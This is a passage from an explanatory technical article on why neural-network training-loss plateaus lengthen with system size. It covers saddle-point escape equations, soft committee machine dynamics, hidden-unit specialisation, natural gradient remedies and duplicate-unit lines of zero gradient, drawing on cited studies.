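# Training-loss plateaus that lengthen with system size in neural networks: causes and diagnosis

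## What a loss plateau is and how size can lengthen it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a single score for how wrong that output is. The usual method, gradient descent, takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A loss plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss barely changes even though it could still fall much further. In many settings, the plateau gets longer as system size grows. System size can mean the number of input dimensions, the number of hidden units (the network's internal computing elements), the depth, the length of text the network reads, or the number of items it has to learn.

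Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, recorded a clear example of a loss plateau. They trained a small BERT model, a transformer built to fill in missing items, on 7×7 matrices with about 30% of the entries hidden. The matrices had rank 2, so the visible entries carried information about the hidden ones. Each training step used 256 fresh matrices. By step 1,000 the model copied the visible entries almost perfectly and wrote 0 for the hidden ones, and it continued to do this until about step 15,000. Then the loss dropped sharply, with no change to the training procedure. The mean squared error on hidden entries fell from about 0.22 on the plateau to about 0.013 at the end of the run, when the error over all entries was near 0.004.

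The length of a plateau is the training time between reaching it and leaving it (criteria for locating the two ends come later). It can be measured in steps, samples, or samples divided by input dimension, and the choice can change its apparent growth with system size by orders of magnitude.

### Saddle points and the usual simplifications

The common explanation for a plateau is that training has come close to a saddle point. The gradient is zero at a saddle point, so gradient descent would never move if it started exactly there, even though the loss falls in some directions. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, marks a direction of escape because the loss curves downward along it. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, call a saddle strict if its lowest Hessian eigenvalue is negative. If the lowest eigenvalue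 is exactly zero, the Hessian alone is not enough to tell whether the point is a saddle or a local minimum. Many of the longest plateaus occur near points of this kind.

Neural networks have many saddles because of their structure. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that whenever a narrow network has a point of zero gradient, a wider network of the same design has zero-gradient points that compute the same function. The best solution for a one-unit network therefore also corresponds to a zero-gradient point in a fifty-unit network, and under mild conditions that point is a saddle. Training from small weights can pass close to one such saddle after another, and the loss plateaus near each.

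Theorists usually study simplified versions of training. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, which turns training into a differential equation. One-pass stochastic gradient descent (one-pass SGD) estimates the gradient from examples that it uses only once, so with one example per step, the training time in steps equals the number of samples. In a teacher-student model, a fixed network, the teacher, labels the examples, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Because the researcher knows the teacher, they can measure how much of it the student has learned.

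### The escape equation

Close to a saddle, the behaviour of a whole network often comes down to one number. Let m be the size of the useful signal in the weights, for example the overlap between a student's weight vector and the direction that matters to the teacher. Suppose that near the saddle the loss depends on m as

L = L₀ − c·m^(q+1)/(q+1).

Gradient flow moves m at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss, which gives the escape equation:

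dm/dt = c·m^q.

Here c is a rate, and q measures how strongly the growth of the signal depends on the signal already present. When q = 1, the loss is quadratic in m, the Hessian has the eigenvalue −c, and the saddle is strict. When q ≥ 2, the second derivative at m = 0 is zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue in that direction, even though the loss falls along it.

Dividing by m^q and integrating from the starting signal m₀ to a level m₁ at which the loss visibly moves gives the wait T:

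- for q = 1, T = (1/c)·ln(m₁/m₀);
- for q > 1, T = (m₀^(1−q) − m₁^(1−q))/(c(q−1)), which is about m₀^(1−q)/(c(q−1)) when m₀ is much smaller than m₁.

The equation also explains why the loss looks flat and then collapses, even though m never changes abruptly. When m has reached a tenth of m₁, the loss has made only 1% of its eventual drop if q = 1, and 0.1% if q = 2. When q = 2, m takes half of the total wait just to double from m₀ to 2m₀.

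This hidden growth can be measured in real training runs. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. They tracked the share of its attention (the weights it uses to combine earlier tokens) that fell on the correct positions. Between steps 50 and 150, that share rose notably while the loss hardly moved.

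The simplest deep network, a chain of r small weights multiplied together, shows where q comes from. The gradient on each weight contains the product of the others, so each weight w grows at a rate roughly proportional to w^(r−1). *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the resulting waits also occur in deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. The wait is constant when one layer starts with small weights, logarithmic in the initial weight scale when two do, and a power law in that scale when three or more do.

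Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, because the squares of a unit vector's d components add up to one. To show how much q matters, we therefore set m₀ = 1/√d, m₁ = 1 and c = 1, and increase d from ten thousand to a million.

| q | Wait | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁶ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½·ln d | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | about √d | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
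| 3 | about d/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 100 times |

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rigorous counterpart of the top row. It studies a teacher with two ReLU units (a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise) and a student of the same form, trained by gradient flow from small weights. The student's two weight vectors first turn towards the direction midway between the teacher's two, come close to a strict saddle, and only then separate. The signal m is their separation within the teacher's plane, which at a random start is about 1/√d of the weight norm. If the separation grows at rate μ and the initial norm is held fixed, the escape time contains the term (1/2μ)·ln d, which matches the escape equation with c = μ. In simulations from random starting weights, the escape time grew roughly linearly with ln d, while the time from escape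 to the final solution hardly depended on d. The flow uses the exact average gradient, so the result gives a time rather than a number of samples.

### Where size enters

Size can lower the rate c. Rawal and DeWeese found that the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and labels, so if enlarging a system weakens this correlation, the plateau lengthens by the same factor. A longer context may also lower c. A transformer whose attention starts out uniform over n tokens gives each relevant token a weight of 1/n, and if c falls as 1/n, doubling the context doubles the plateau's length.

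The table shows that a smaller starting signal m₀ lengthens the plateau mildly when q = 1 and severely when q is larger. Adding layers with small weights both shrinks m₀ and raises q, which is why deep networks with small weights train so slowly.

The escape equation gives a flow time, and dividing it by the learning rate, the size of each step, gives the number of steps. In one-pass SGD with one example per step, the gradient carries sampling noise in all d coordinates, and the learning rate has to fall roughly as 1/d to keep the noise from overwhelming the signal. The q = 1 waits of 4.6 and 6.9 then become about 46,000 and 6.9 million steps, so the wait grows 150 times in steps, compared with 1.5 times in flow time.

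*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) proves that, for all but the easiest targets, one-pass SGD uses nearly all its samples in a search phase, in which the network acquires its first non-trivial correlation with the hidden direction. The descent afterwards needs only a number of samples proportional to the dimension. The number of samples the search needs depends on the information exponent, the lowest degree at which the target function provides a usable signal from a random start.

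Finally, a larger problem may contain more features to learn. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, solved a model in which feature k switches on after a time of about (1/c_k)·ln(1/ε), where c_k is the feature's own rate and ε is the initial weight scale. Each feature therefore has its own q = 1 wait. If the rates fall as 1/k, the hundredth feature takes a hundred times as long as the first. The loss curve then shows a staircase of plateaus, provided the steps are far enough apart to see. With very many features whose rates and strengths fall off as power laws, the same model produces a smooth power-law decline with no visible plateau, so a slow decline without plateaus can have the same origin.

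Making a system bigger does not always lengthen the plateau. In the matrix-completion task of Gopalani and colleagues, the loss dropped earlier with six layers than with four, and going to eight or twelve layers changed little. Enlarging the network is different from enlarging the problem, and a larger network may well start with a better signal or a faster rate.

### What the general theorems on saddles establish

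*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that if all saddles of a smooth loss are strict, gradient descent from a random start with a sufficiently small constant step size converges to a local minimum or drives the loss to minus infinity, with probability one. This result does not depend on other details of the network, but it gives no bound on how long gradient descent takes.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function in d dimensions on which gradient descent must pass d saddles one after another to reach a minimum. As it leaves one saddle, it drifts closer to the next, so each escape starts from a smaller m₀ than the last. The time at the i-th saddle grows as κ^i for some factor κ above 1, which makes the total time exponential in d. With κ = 2, the tenth saddle would take 512 times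 as long as the first.

Adding noise solves this problem. Jin and colleagues analysed a version of gradient descent that adds a small random perturbation whenever the gradient becomes tiny. The starting points from which descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random perturbation is very unlikely to land in it. Their bound on the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of d. In the escape equation, the perturbation sets a minimum size for m₀. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to stochastic gradients with added perturbations, again with only a polylogarithmic dependence on dimension.

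The bound of Jin and colleagues does not rule out plateaus that grow faster than logarithmically with size in noisy training. It holds the smoothness constants of the loss and the required accuracy fixed, and these may change with size in a real family of networks. It is also an upper limit on the time for one algorithm, which deliberately adds noise in every direction. The noise from sampling examples need not have a useful component along the escape direction. The function built by Du and colleagues is a worst case, and it does not show that any actual network faces a chain of saddles of that kind.

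More fundamentally, the saddles may not be strict. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews a result that networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, while deeper ones also have non-strict saddles, for instance where all weights are zero. Training from small weights starts near that point. Rawal and DeWeese note that the Hessian there need not have a negative eigenvalue, which is the case q ≥ 2. The perturbed algorithm is guaranteed to reach a point with almost no gradient and no strongly negative curvature, but a degenerate saddle already meets both conditions, so the guarantee can hold while the network is still on the plateau. Predicting the length of a plateau requires finding c, m₀ and q for the network and data in question.

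### Grokking and poor minima

In grokking, a network first reaches a low training loss, and its test loss falls suddenly much later. On the plateaus discussed so far, the training loss itself is stuck, so plotting both losses is usually enough to tell the two apart. When every batch contains new examples, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, training and test loss are practically the same, so the delay seen in grokking cannot occur.

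Telling a plateau from a poor local minimum is harder. At a local minimum no small move lowers the loss, so further training doesn't help, but over a finite run the two loss curves may look identical. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, where they trained four-layer transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Longer rows multiplied the length of the plateau, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

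The experiment shows that these transformers can represent the solution and that the delay comes from finding the right cells. It does not strictly rule out a poor minimum at 512 cells, because the bias changes the loss surface as well as the starting point. On shorter rows, however, the models left the plateau without the bias, after a wait that grew with row length. The flat curve at 512 cells is therefore more likely to reflect a longer wait than a poor minimum, though only a longer run without the bias would confirm this.

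## Two-layer networks whose hidden units have not yet specialised

When the hidden units of a network start out nearly alike, gradient descent can first drive all of them to almost the same weights. The loss then stays flat until small differences between the units grow large enough for each to specialise in a different part of the task. In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* solved a model in which explicit formulas give the plateau's height, its length and the direction of escape.

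### The soft committee machine

The student network has d inputs, K hidden units and one output. Hidden unit i has a weight vector J_i. For an input ξ it computes x_i = J_i·ξ and passes the result through g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The network simply adds up the results:

output = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_K).

The output weights stay fixed at 1, so training changes only the vectors J_i. Physicists call this design a soft committee machine. The teacher has the same form, with M hidden units, weight vectors B_n and activations y_n = B_n·ξ. Saad and Solla focus on teacher vectors that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The components of each input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

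Training is one-pass SGD with one example per step. Each example changes the weights of unit i by

(η/d)·δ_i·ξ, where δ_i = g′(x_i)·(teacher output − student output).

Here η is the learning rate. The difference in brackets is the same for every hidden unit, and so is ξ. West and Saad (1997) point out in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks* that only the factor g′(x_i) distinguishes one unit from another. If that factor hardly varies between units, they all receive nearly the same update.

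The student has K·d weights, but its average loss depends on far fewer numbers. For large d, the activations x_i and y_n follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and their covariances determine it completely. These covariances are the overlaps between weight vectors:

- Q_ik = J_i·J_k, between two student units (Q_ii is a unit's squared length);
- R_in = J_i·B_n, between a student unit and a teacher unit;
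- T_nm = B_n·B_m, between two teacher units, which the task fixes in advance.

With three units in each network, fifteen numbers describe the student, however large d is.

The natural clock is α, the number of examples divided by d. In the limit of large d the randomness of individual examples averages out, and the overlaps obey ordinary differential equations:

dR_in/dα = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

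The angle brackets denote averages over the Gaussian activations. The η² term represents the noise from learning on single examples, and it becomes negligible when η is small. For the erf function every average has a closed form, which Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write out. The terms proportional to η, for instance, all consist of averages over three activations u, v and w with covariances C:

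⟨g′(u)·v·g(w)⟩ = (2/π)·[C_vw(1 + C_uu) − C_uv·C_uw] / [(1 + C_uu)·√((1 + C_uu)(1 + C_ww) − C_uw²)].

The right-hand sides therefore contain nothing but overlaps, and a computer can solve the equations without simulating a network at all.

*The Learning Dynamics of a Universal Approximator* reviews three of the model's simplifications: infinite d, fixed output weights and hidden units without biases (adjustable constants added to x_i). It treats the missing biases as a more serious restriction than the fixed output weights, because the input weights usually dominate the dynamics. West and Saad mention evidence that biases break the symmetry between units more strongly than anything else, so the model may exaggerate the plateau of a network with trainable biases. The model's uncorrelated inputs also matter, and *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) observes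 that such plateaus seldom occur in practical training.

### From a common direction to separate roles

Saad and Solla illustrate the dynamics with K = M = 3 and η = 0.1. They draw the squared lengths of the student vectors at random between 0 and 0.5 and all other overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². A random overlap is about 1/√d, so values this small correspond to an input dimension of around 10²⁴. These small initial overlaps make the plateau unusually long and easy to see.

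At first the loss falls quickly as all three student vectors turn towards the sum of the teacher vectors and the nine overlaps R_in rise to a common value. The loss then levels off. Much later, each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit begins to rise while its other overlaps shrink. The student vectors then grow longer and become perpendicular to each other, and the loss falls to zero. Which student unit matches which teacher unit depends on the tiny initial differences.

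The plateau corresponds to a fixed point of the equations, and for small η its position is easy to work out. If every student vector equals the same multiple R of the sum of the K teacher vectors, then Q_ik = K·R² for every pair of units. Putting this into the equation for R and setting the derivative to zero gives

(2K − 1)Q² + (2K − 2)Q − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is

Q* = 1/(2K − 1), and therefore R* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)).

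For K = 3 these are 0.2 and about 0.26. The loss at the fixed point is

(K/π)·[π/6 − K·arcsin(1/(2K))],

or 0.0203 for K = 3. A student whose output is always zero would have a loss of K/6 = 0.5, so 96% of the loss has already gone when the plateau begins.

The remaining 4% is the part of the task that requires the units to differ. Near zero, g is almost a straight line, and a sum of straight-line units depends only on the sum of their weight vectors. Identical student units can reproduce that sum, but not the curvature of each teacher unit along its own direction. West and Saad add that Q* falls roughly as 1/K, which pushes the student units further into the nearly straight part of g as the networks grow. The factor g′(x_i), the only one that distinguishes the units, then varies even less.

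Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this permutation symmetry, the average gradient can't separate identical units, so a perfectly symmetric student that followed the average equations would stay at the fixed point forever. A student can escape only if its units differ at initialisation or sampling noise makes them differ.

At larger learning rates, the plateau loss is higher than predicted. Saad and Solla found that the overlaps between different student units match the predicted 0.2, but that the squared lengths of the student vectors exceed it by an amount Δ, because each vector keeps a random component outside the space spanned by the teacher vectors. To first order, this raises the loss by (K/π)·√((2K − 1)/(2K + 1))·Δ. For K = 3, a Δ of 0.01 raises the plateau from 0.0203 to about 0.028.

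### The direction of escape and the ln d law

To find how the network escapes the fixed point, Saad and Solla linearised the equations around it for small η. The only kind of disturbance that grows raises each student unit's overlap with "its" teacher unit by a small amount r and lowers its overlap with each of the other K − 1 teacher units by r/(K − 1). Each student vector turns towards its own teacher vector, within the space of the teacher vectors, so the student vectors spread out from their common direction while their sum stays the same. To first order in r, their lengths, their overlaps with each other and the loss don't change.

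The disturbance grows exponentially. It increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a rescaled time τ/η, where

τ = (π/2K)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK for large K. This is the escape equation with q = 1, with r as the signal m and η/τ as the rate c. The saddle is therefore strict, and the wait is

α ≈ (τ/η)·ln(1/r₀),

apart from a constant that depends on where one takes the plateau to end. For K = 3, τ is 21.7, so with η = 0.1 each factor of e takes 217 units of α. Starting from an asymmetry of 10⁻¹², the formula gives a wait of about 6,000.

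With ordinary random starting weights, r₀ is about 1/√d, so that ln(1/r₀) = ½·ln d and

α ≈ (τ/2η)·ln d, or about (τ/2η)·d·ln d samples.

In the same three-unit example, the plateau lasts about 1,000 units of α (10 million samples) for a student with 10,000 inputs, and about 1,500 units (1.5 billion samples) for one with a million inputs.

Making the starting weights more symmetric can lengthen the plateau only to a limited extent. Each example shifts an overlap by a random amount of order η/d. Over d examples these shifts add up to about η/√d, so sampling noise soon produces an asymmetry that scales with d in the same way as that of a random start.

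Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler provide the main independent check on the logarithm in *Transient dynamics of on-line learning in two-layered neural networks* (1996). Rattray and Saad (1999) report in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks* that Biehl and colleagues found that the plateau under gradient descent grows logarithmically with input dimension. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, also describe the length as depending on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry, and note that mathematicians have since made the differential-equation approach rigorous for a fixed number of hidden units. The ln d term that Li and colleagues derived for two ReLU units under gradient flow has the same origin.

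Real networks have a finite d, and their overlaps fluctuate around the solution of the equations. In *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996) calculated that these fluctuations peak at the onset of specialisation and are larger when the starting point is more symmetric. Repeated runs should therefore differ most in when the plateau ends, so a single run per size is weak evidence for any scaling law.

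### How the wait depends on the number of hidden units

Published results for how the plateau length grows with K range from K to K^(8/3). They differ mainly because the studies used different output scalings and different learning rates as K grows. In all of them the teacher grows along with the student (K = M), so the results apply to a larger network learning a harder task.

With Saad and Solla's plain sum and a small fixed η, the plateau lengthens in proportion to K, since τ is about 2πK. West and Saad divide the output by √K, which keeps its typical size constant as K grows. This shrinks both the error and its derivative by a factor of √K, so every update is slower by a factor of K. At the same η, the plateau then lengthens as K².

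However, a fixed η is unrealistic for the plain sum. Saad and Solla show that, near the final solution, training converges only if η is below about 5.4/K. If the learning rate falls as 1/K, the wait is again of order K² rather than K. But this limit applies to the end of training, when the units have specialised. On the plateau, the student units are strongly correlated, so their errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and their components outside the teacher's space also grow. West and Saad found numerically that the learning rate giving the fastest escape falls as K^(−2/3) even after the division by √K. This corresponds to K^(−5/3) for the plain sum, so at these rates both conventions give the same wait.

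| Output and learning rate | Wait in rescaled time | Growth from K = 10 to K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, fixed small η | K | 10 times |
| Plain sum with small η falling as 1/K, or sum divided by √K with fixed small η | K² | 100 times |
| Either output, with the η that gives the fastest escape | K^(8/3) | about 460 times |

The last row is the most useful for comparing networks that have each been tuned properly. It is also the least certain, because West and Saad reduced the equations to four unknowns by assuming that all hidden units behave alike apart from their labels. Rattray and Saad report that simulations with random starting weights agree well with this reduced system for K up to 10. They also say that other fixed points exist, and that their importance at large K is unclear. If the width grows in proportion to d, the number of overlaps diverges, and Zhou and colleagues describe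 the distribution of the overlaps instead of tracking each one.

The teacher also affects the length of the plateau, which complicates comparisons across sizes. West and Saad varied T, the squared length of the teacher vectors. When T is small, the teacher's units are nearly linear and hard for the student to tell apart, so the plateau lengthens as 1/T². Inoue, Park and Okada (2003), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, instead varied the angle κ between the vectors of a two-unit teacher, from 90° down to about 10°. The plateau lengthened roughly as κ⁻³, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long. Their formula for the escape rate near the saddle, proportional to sin²κ, predicts only a fourfold increase. Their criterion may explain part of the difference, because it counts any period of sufficiently slow improvement as plateau,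 which can include slow progress after the escape. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and random starting weights, the loss curves closely followed the equations.

### What shortens the plateau

For small η, the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the simplest remedy is to raise η, up to the point where the weights begin to diverge. Another is to introduce asymmetry between the hidden units. Barber and colleagues added a term to the update that encourages the units to differ, and it typically cut training time significantly. Such terms don't always work. West and Saad describe an earlier method that penalised the student unless its hidden units kept a prescribed order. It helped in a very simple network, but when the teacher vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the student stayed trapped indefinitely.

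West and Saad's remedy, adaptive back-propagation, replaces g′(x_i) in the update with g′(βx_i). With β above 1, this factor falls off more steeply as the activation grows, which magnifies small differences between units. For very small η and the best choice of β, the plateau length grows as K, compared with K² for ordinary gradient descent. Most of this advantage disappears when both methods use their best learning rates. The plateau length then grows as K^(5/2) instead of K^(8/3), an improvement by a factor of K^(1/6), or about two at K = 100.

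Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each small change in the weights alters the network's output. If two student units are almost identical, moving them apart hardly alters the output, so the matrix is nearly zero in that direction and its inverse is very large. The method therefore takes a large step in the direction where ordinary gradient descent takes a tiny one.

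Inoue and colleagues worked this out for two student units separated by a small angle λ. Near the saddle and for small η,

- ordinary gradient descent gives dλ/dα = c₁·λ·sin²κ;
- natural gradient descent gives dλ/dα = 2η·tan²(κ/2)/λ.

The constant c₁ is proportional to η. Units that are closer together separate more slowly under the first equation but faster under the second, so in the second case the saddle repels them. Integrating the second equation from λ₀ to λ₁ gives a time of (λ₁² − λ₀²)/(4η·tan²(κ/2)), which hardly depends on λ₀ when λ₀ is small. The ln d term and the plateau therefore disappear. In the numerical solutions, the loss fell exponentially at every teacher angle tested.

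The plateau disappears completely only with a very small learning rate. Rattray and Saad found that with larger steps, sampling noise brings back a plateau, usually a shorter one. They solved the equations for K = M = 2 and η = 0.05 with initial overlaps that correspond to about 10⁶ inputs, and again with overlaps a thousand times smaller, as for 10¹² inputs. The plateau lengthened, apparently logarithmically, although two runs are too few to establish this. With the best learning rate for each method, the plateau's length grew as K² for natural gradient descent and K^(8/3) for ordinary gradient descent.

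They also trained a two-unit student on teachers with one, two and three hidden units. Ordinary gradient descent performed very similarly on all three, while natural gradient descent had no obvious plateau on the one-unit teacher and did worse as the teacher became more complex. The student's interchangeable units thus seem to slow ordinary gradient descent more than the difficulty of the task does.

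These results assume the exact Fisher matrix is available. Computing it requires the distribution of the inputs, and inverting it takes a lot of computation unless the inputs have a convenient form such as uncorrelated Gaussian noise. Rattray and Saad mention an approximation that updates the inverse during training, but it adds a parameter to tune.

To study how short the plateau could be under any rule that learns from one example at a time, Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived the update that lowers the average loss most per example, given the current overlaps. They simulated this rule with 5,000 inputs. For a two-unit student and a two-unit teacher, the plateau was far shorter than with ordinary gradient descent at η = 1.5. The rule lengthened the student vectors and pushed them in opposite directions, which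 amplified the differences between them. With a one-unit teacher, it switched off the extra student unit by about α = 1 and avoided the long plateau.

The rule requires the input distribution and the student's overlaps with the teacher, but a real learner cannot observe those overlaps directly. It is best treated as evidence that the examples contain enough information for a much earlier escape. It does not set a strict lower limit on the wait, because taking the best step at each moment may not produce the fastest escape overall.

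### ReLU units

Modern networks mostly use ReLU units instead of erf. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, derived the equations for ReLU at small η and found the same kind of plateau. With K = M = 2, all four overlaps between student and teacher settle at about 0.52. The plateau has a single unstable direction, along which each student unit moves towards one teacher unit and away from the other. Simulations with 10,000 inputs agreed with the theory.

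The growth rate in that direction is 0.24 per unit of η. Saad and Solla's formula gives 1/τ = 0.066 for two erf units, so at equal η the ReLU student escapes between three and four times as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates ReLU's advantage, because the two kinds of unit respond with different strengths to the same input and may not be stable at the same learning rates. The escape time still depends logarithmically on the initial asymmetry, because the growth is still exponential.

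Erf and ReLU students differ more clearly when the student has more hidden units than the teacher. Straat and Biehl trained a student with three hidden units on a teacher with two. With erf, the extra unit's weights shrank to zero, while with ReLU, two student units each ended up with half the weight vector of the same teacher unit. Any other split would have worked equally well, because multiplying a ReLU unit's weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Both students eventually reached zero loss.

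Studying larger learning rates requires the η² term, which has no known closed form for ReLU. *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025) approximates it with a series and checks the result against ten simulations with 1,000 inputs. The teacher had two perpendicular units of different lengths, so the task was slightly asymmetric. As η increased, the plateau became shorter and occurred at a higher loss, much as with erf units. Above η ≈ 1.22, the loss rose for part of training instead of falling steadily. The fixed point behind the plateau disappeared at η ≈ 1.2545, and above η ≈ 1.2575, only 0.24% higher, the weights grew without limit.

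## Duplicate hidden units, and why some datasets show no plateau

In the soft committee machine, every hidden unit has an output weight of 1. Most networks train their output weights too, so two identical hidden units can split a single output weight between them in infinitely many ways. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that these splits form lines of zero-gradient points. Small networks plateau on some datasets and seem not to on others, even though this construction works for any data and so suggests that plateaus should be common. Much of the difference comes from the size and spread of the inputs.

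### Splitting one unit into two

In a network with one output, that output is the sum of v·g(J·ξ) over the hidden units, where ξ is the input, J is a unit's input weight vector and v is its output weight. Suppose training has brought a small network to a point of zero gradient, and we then replace one of its hidden units with two copies. Both copies keep J, but their output weights are a·v and (1 − a)·v. Together they contribute exactly what the original unit did, so the loss is the same for every value of a.

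The gradient is also still zero. The gradient for each output weight equals the one in the small network, because it depends only on J and the errors. The gradient for each copy's input weights equals the small network's gradient multiplied by a or 1 − a. As a varies, the small network's single zero-gradient point therefore becomes a straight line of zero-gradient points in the larger network.

To find out whether the loss can fall from a point on this line, move the copies apart by a small vector u while keeping their weighted average at J:

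J₁ = J + (1 − a)·u and J₂ = J − a·u.

The first-order changes in the output cancel. The second-order change alters the loss by about

½·a(1 − a)·uᵀHu, where H = v·Σ e·g″(J·ξ)·ξξᵀ.

The sum is over the training examples, and e is the network's output minus the label for squared error, or the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for other losses. The matrix H is the same along the whole line, but a(1 − a) is positive only when a is between 0 and 1.

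Fukumizu and Amari worked through an example with one input, no biases and the logistic function g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). They drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution and labelled them with 2g(ξ) − g(4ξ) plus a little noise. The best one-unit network was 0.984·g(0.475ξ), and H, here a single number, was 1.910.

Splitting that unit equally (a = ½) gives two copies with output weights of 0.492 each. Separating them raises the loss by about 0.24u², so this point is a local minimum. Fukumizu and Amari tried a million random points close to it and found a higher loss at every one. The network computes the same function at a = 1.5, but there the output weights are 1.476 and −0.492, and separating the copies lowers the loss by about 0.72u², so that point is a saddle. Since the target has output weights of 2 and −1, a student on the part of the line with two positive weights has to turn one of them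 negative before it can fit the data.

### Where the line attracts

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call H the inner Hessian and extend the analysis to any number of copies. They assume one output, squared error and a smooth function g. The copies' shares of the original output weight must add up to 1, and individual shares may be negative. If the small network is at a local minimum with non-zero loss, the signs of H's eigenvalues determine which points are local minima of the larger network:

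| Eigenvalues of the inner Hessian | Local minima | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Points where every share is positive | All other points |
| All negative | Points where one share is positive and the rest are negative | All other points |
| Some positive, some negative | None | All points |

If H is nonzero but has some zero eigenvalues, any point that fits neither pattern of shares is still guaranteed to be a saddle, such as when a unit is split three ways with two positive shares and one negative. With only two copies, this guarantee covers only a = 0 and a = 1. Splitting a unit at a saddle of the small network gives only saddles. In contrast, every point is a local minimum if small changes to the unit's weights don't change its output on any training example.

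An attracting region requires all the eigenvalues of H to have the same sign, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of inputs grows. With one input and no bias, H has only one eigenvalue, so the condition holds unless H is zero. In a simulation with two inputs, Fukumizu and Amari often found eigenvalues of both signs, though for some training sets the signs agreed.

These results describe the shape of the loss and give no training times, but the time to escape differs between the two kinds of region. Near a saddle where a is neither 0 nor 1, the difference between the copies grows exponentially, as in the escape equation with q = 1. In an attracting region, that difference shrinks, and the network can leave only if noise from individual examples carries it along the line to a = 0 or a = 1, where one copy has zero output weight. Even there, the curvature is zero and the loss falls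 only as the cube of the distance, which corresponds to q = 2.

Fukumizu and Amari tested this by starting a three-unit network close to an attracting segment and training it on one example at a time. The loss hardly fell for about 50,000 passes through the 100 examples, or 5 million updates, and then dropped steeply.

Although noise can help, Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) found regions in Fukumizu and Amari's model where the noise in stochastic gradient descent itself produces a strong plateau, making learning much slower than gradient descent without noise. According to *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines*, plateaus also become extremely serious when the best solution lies close to a region of redundant units.

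### IRIS and MNIST

Every two-layer network has these lines of duplicate units, whatever data it learns from. In *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, Yoshida and Okada asked why plateaus are nevertheless rare in practice. They trained a ReLU network with four hidden units to classify flowers into three species using IRIS, a small dataset with four measurements per flower, and another with 20 hidden units on MNIST, which contains 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In 100 runs from random starts on each dataset, the IRIS runs showed plateaus, but the MNIST runs did not appear to.

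This comparison changes the width, the task and the number of outputs along with the inputs. The number of outputs alone could matter, because Fukumizu and Amari showed that with several outputs every point on the line of duplicates is a saddle. Yoshida and Okada therefore ran a second experiment using the same teacher-student model for every dataset, with two hidden units and one output. They took the inputs from IRIS, MNIST or a normal distribution, and the teacher supplied the labels. The loss curves still differed dramatically between datasets, so the original labels and the network's width cannot be the whole explanation. However, the input dimension also differed between datasets, and was 4 for IRIS and 784 for MNIST.

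To isolate the effect of the inputs, they extended Saad and Solla's equations to inputs with any covariance matrix Σ. The overlap between two student units becomes JᵢᵀΣJₖ. Its rate of change involves overlaps containing Σ², whose rates involve Σ³, and so on. The chain ends because Σ, with L distinct eigenvalues, satisfies a polynomial equation of degree L, so L sets of overlaps are enough. The equations depend on the data only through the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the input variances along the principal directions.

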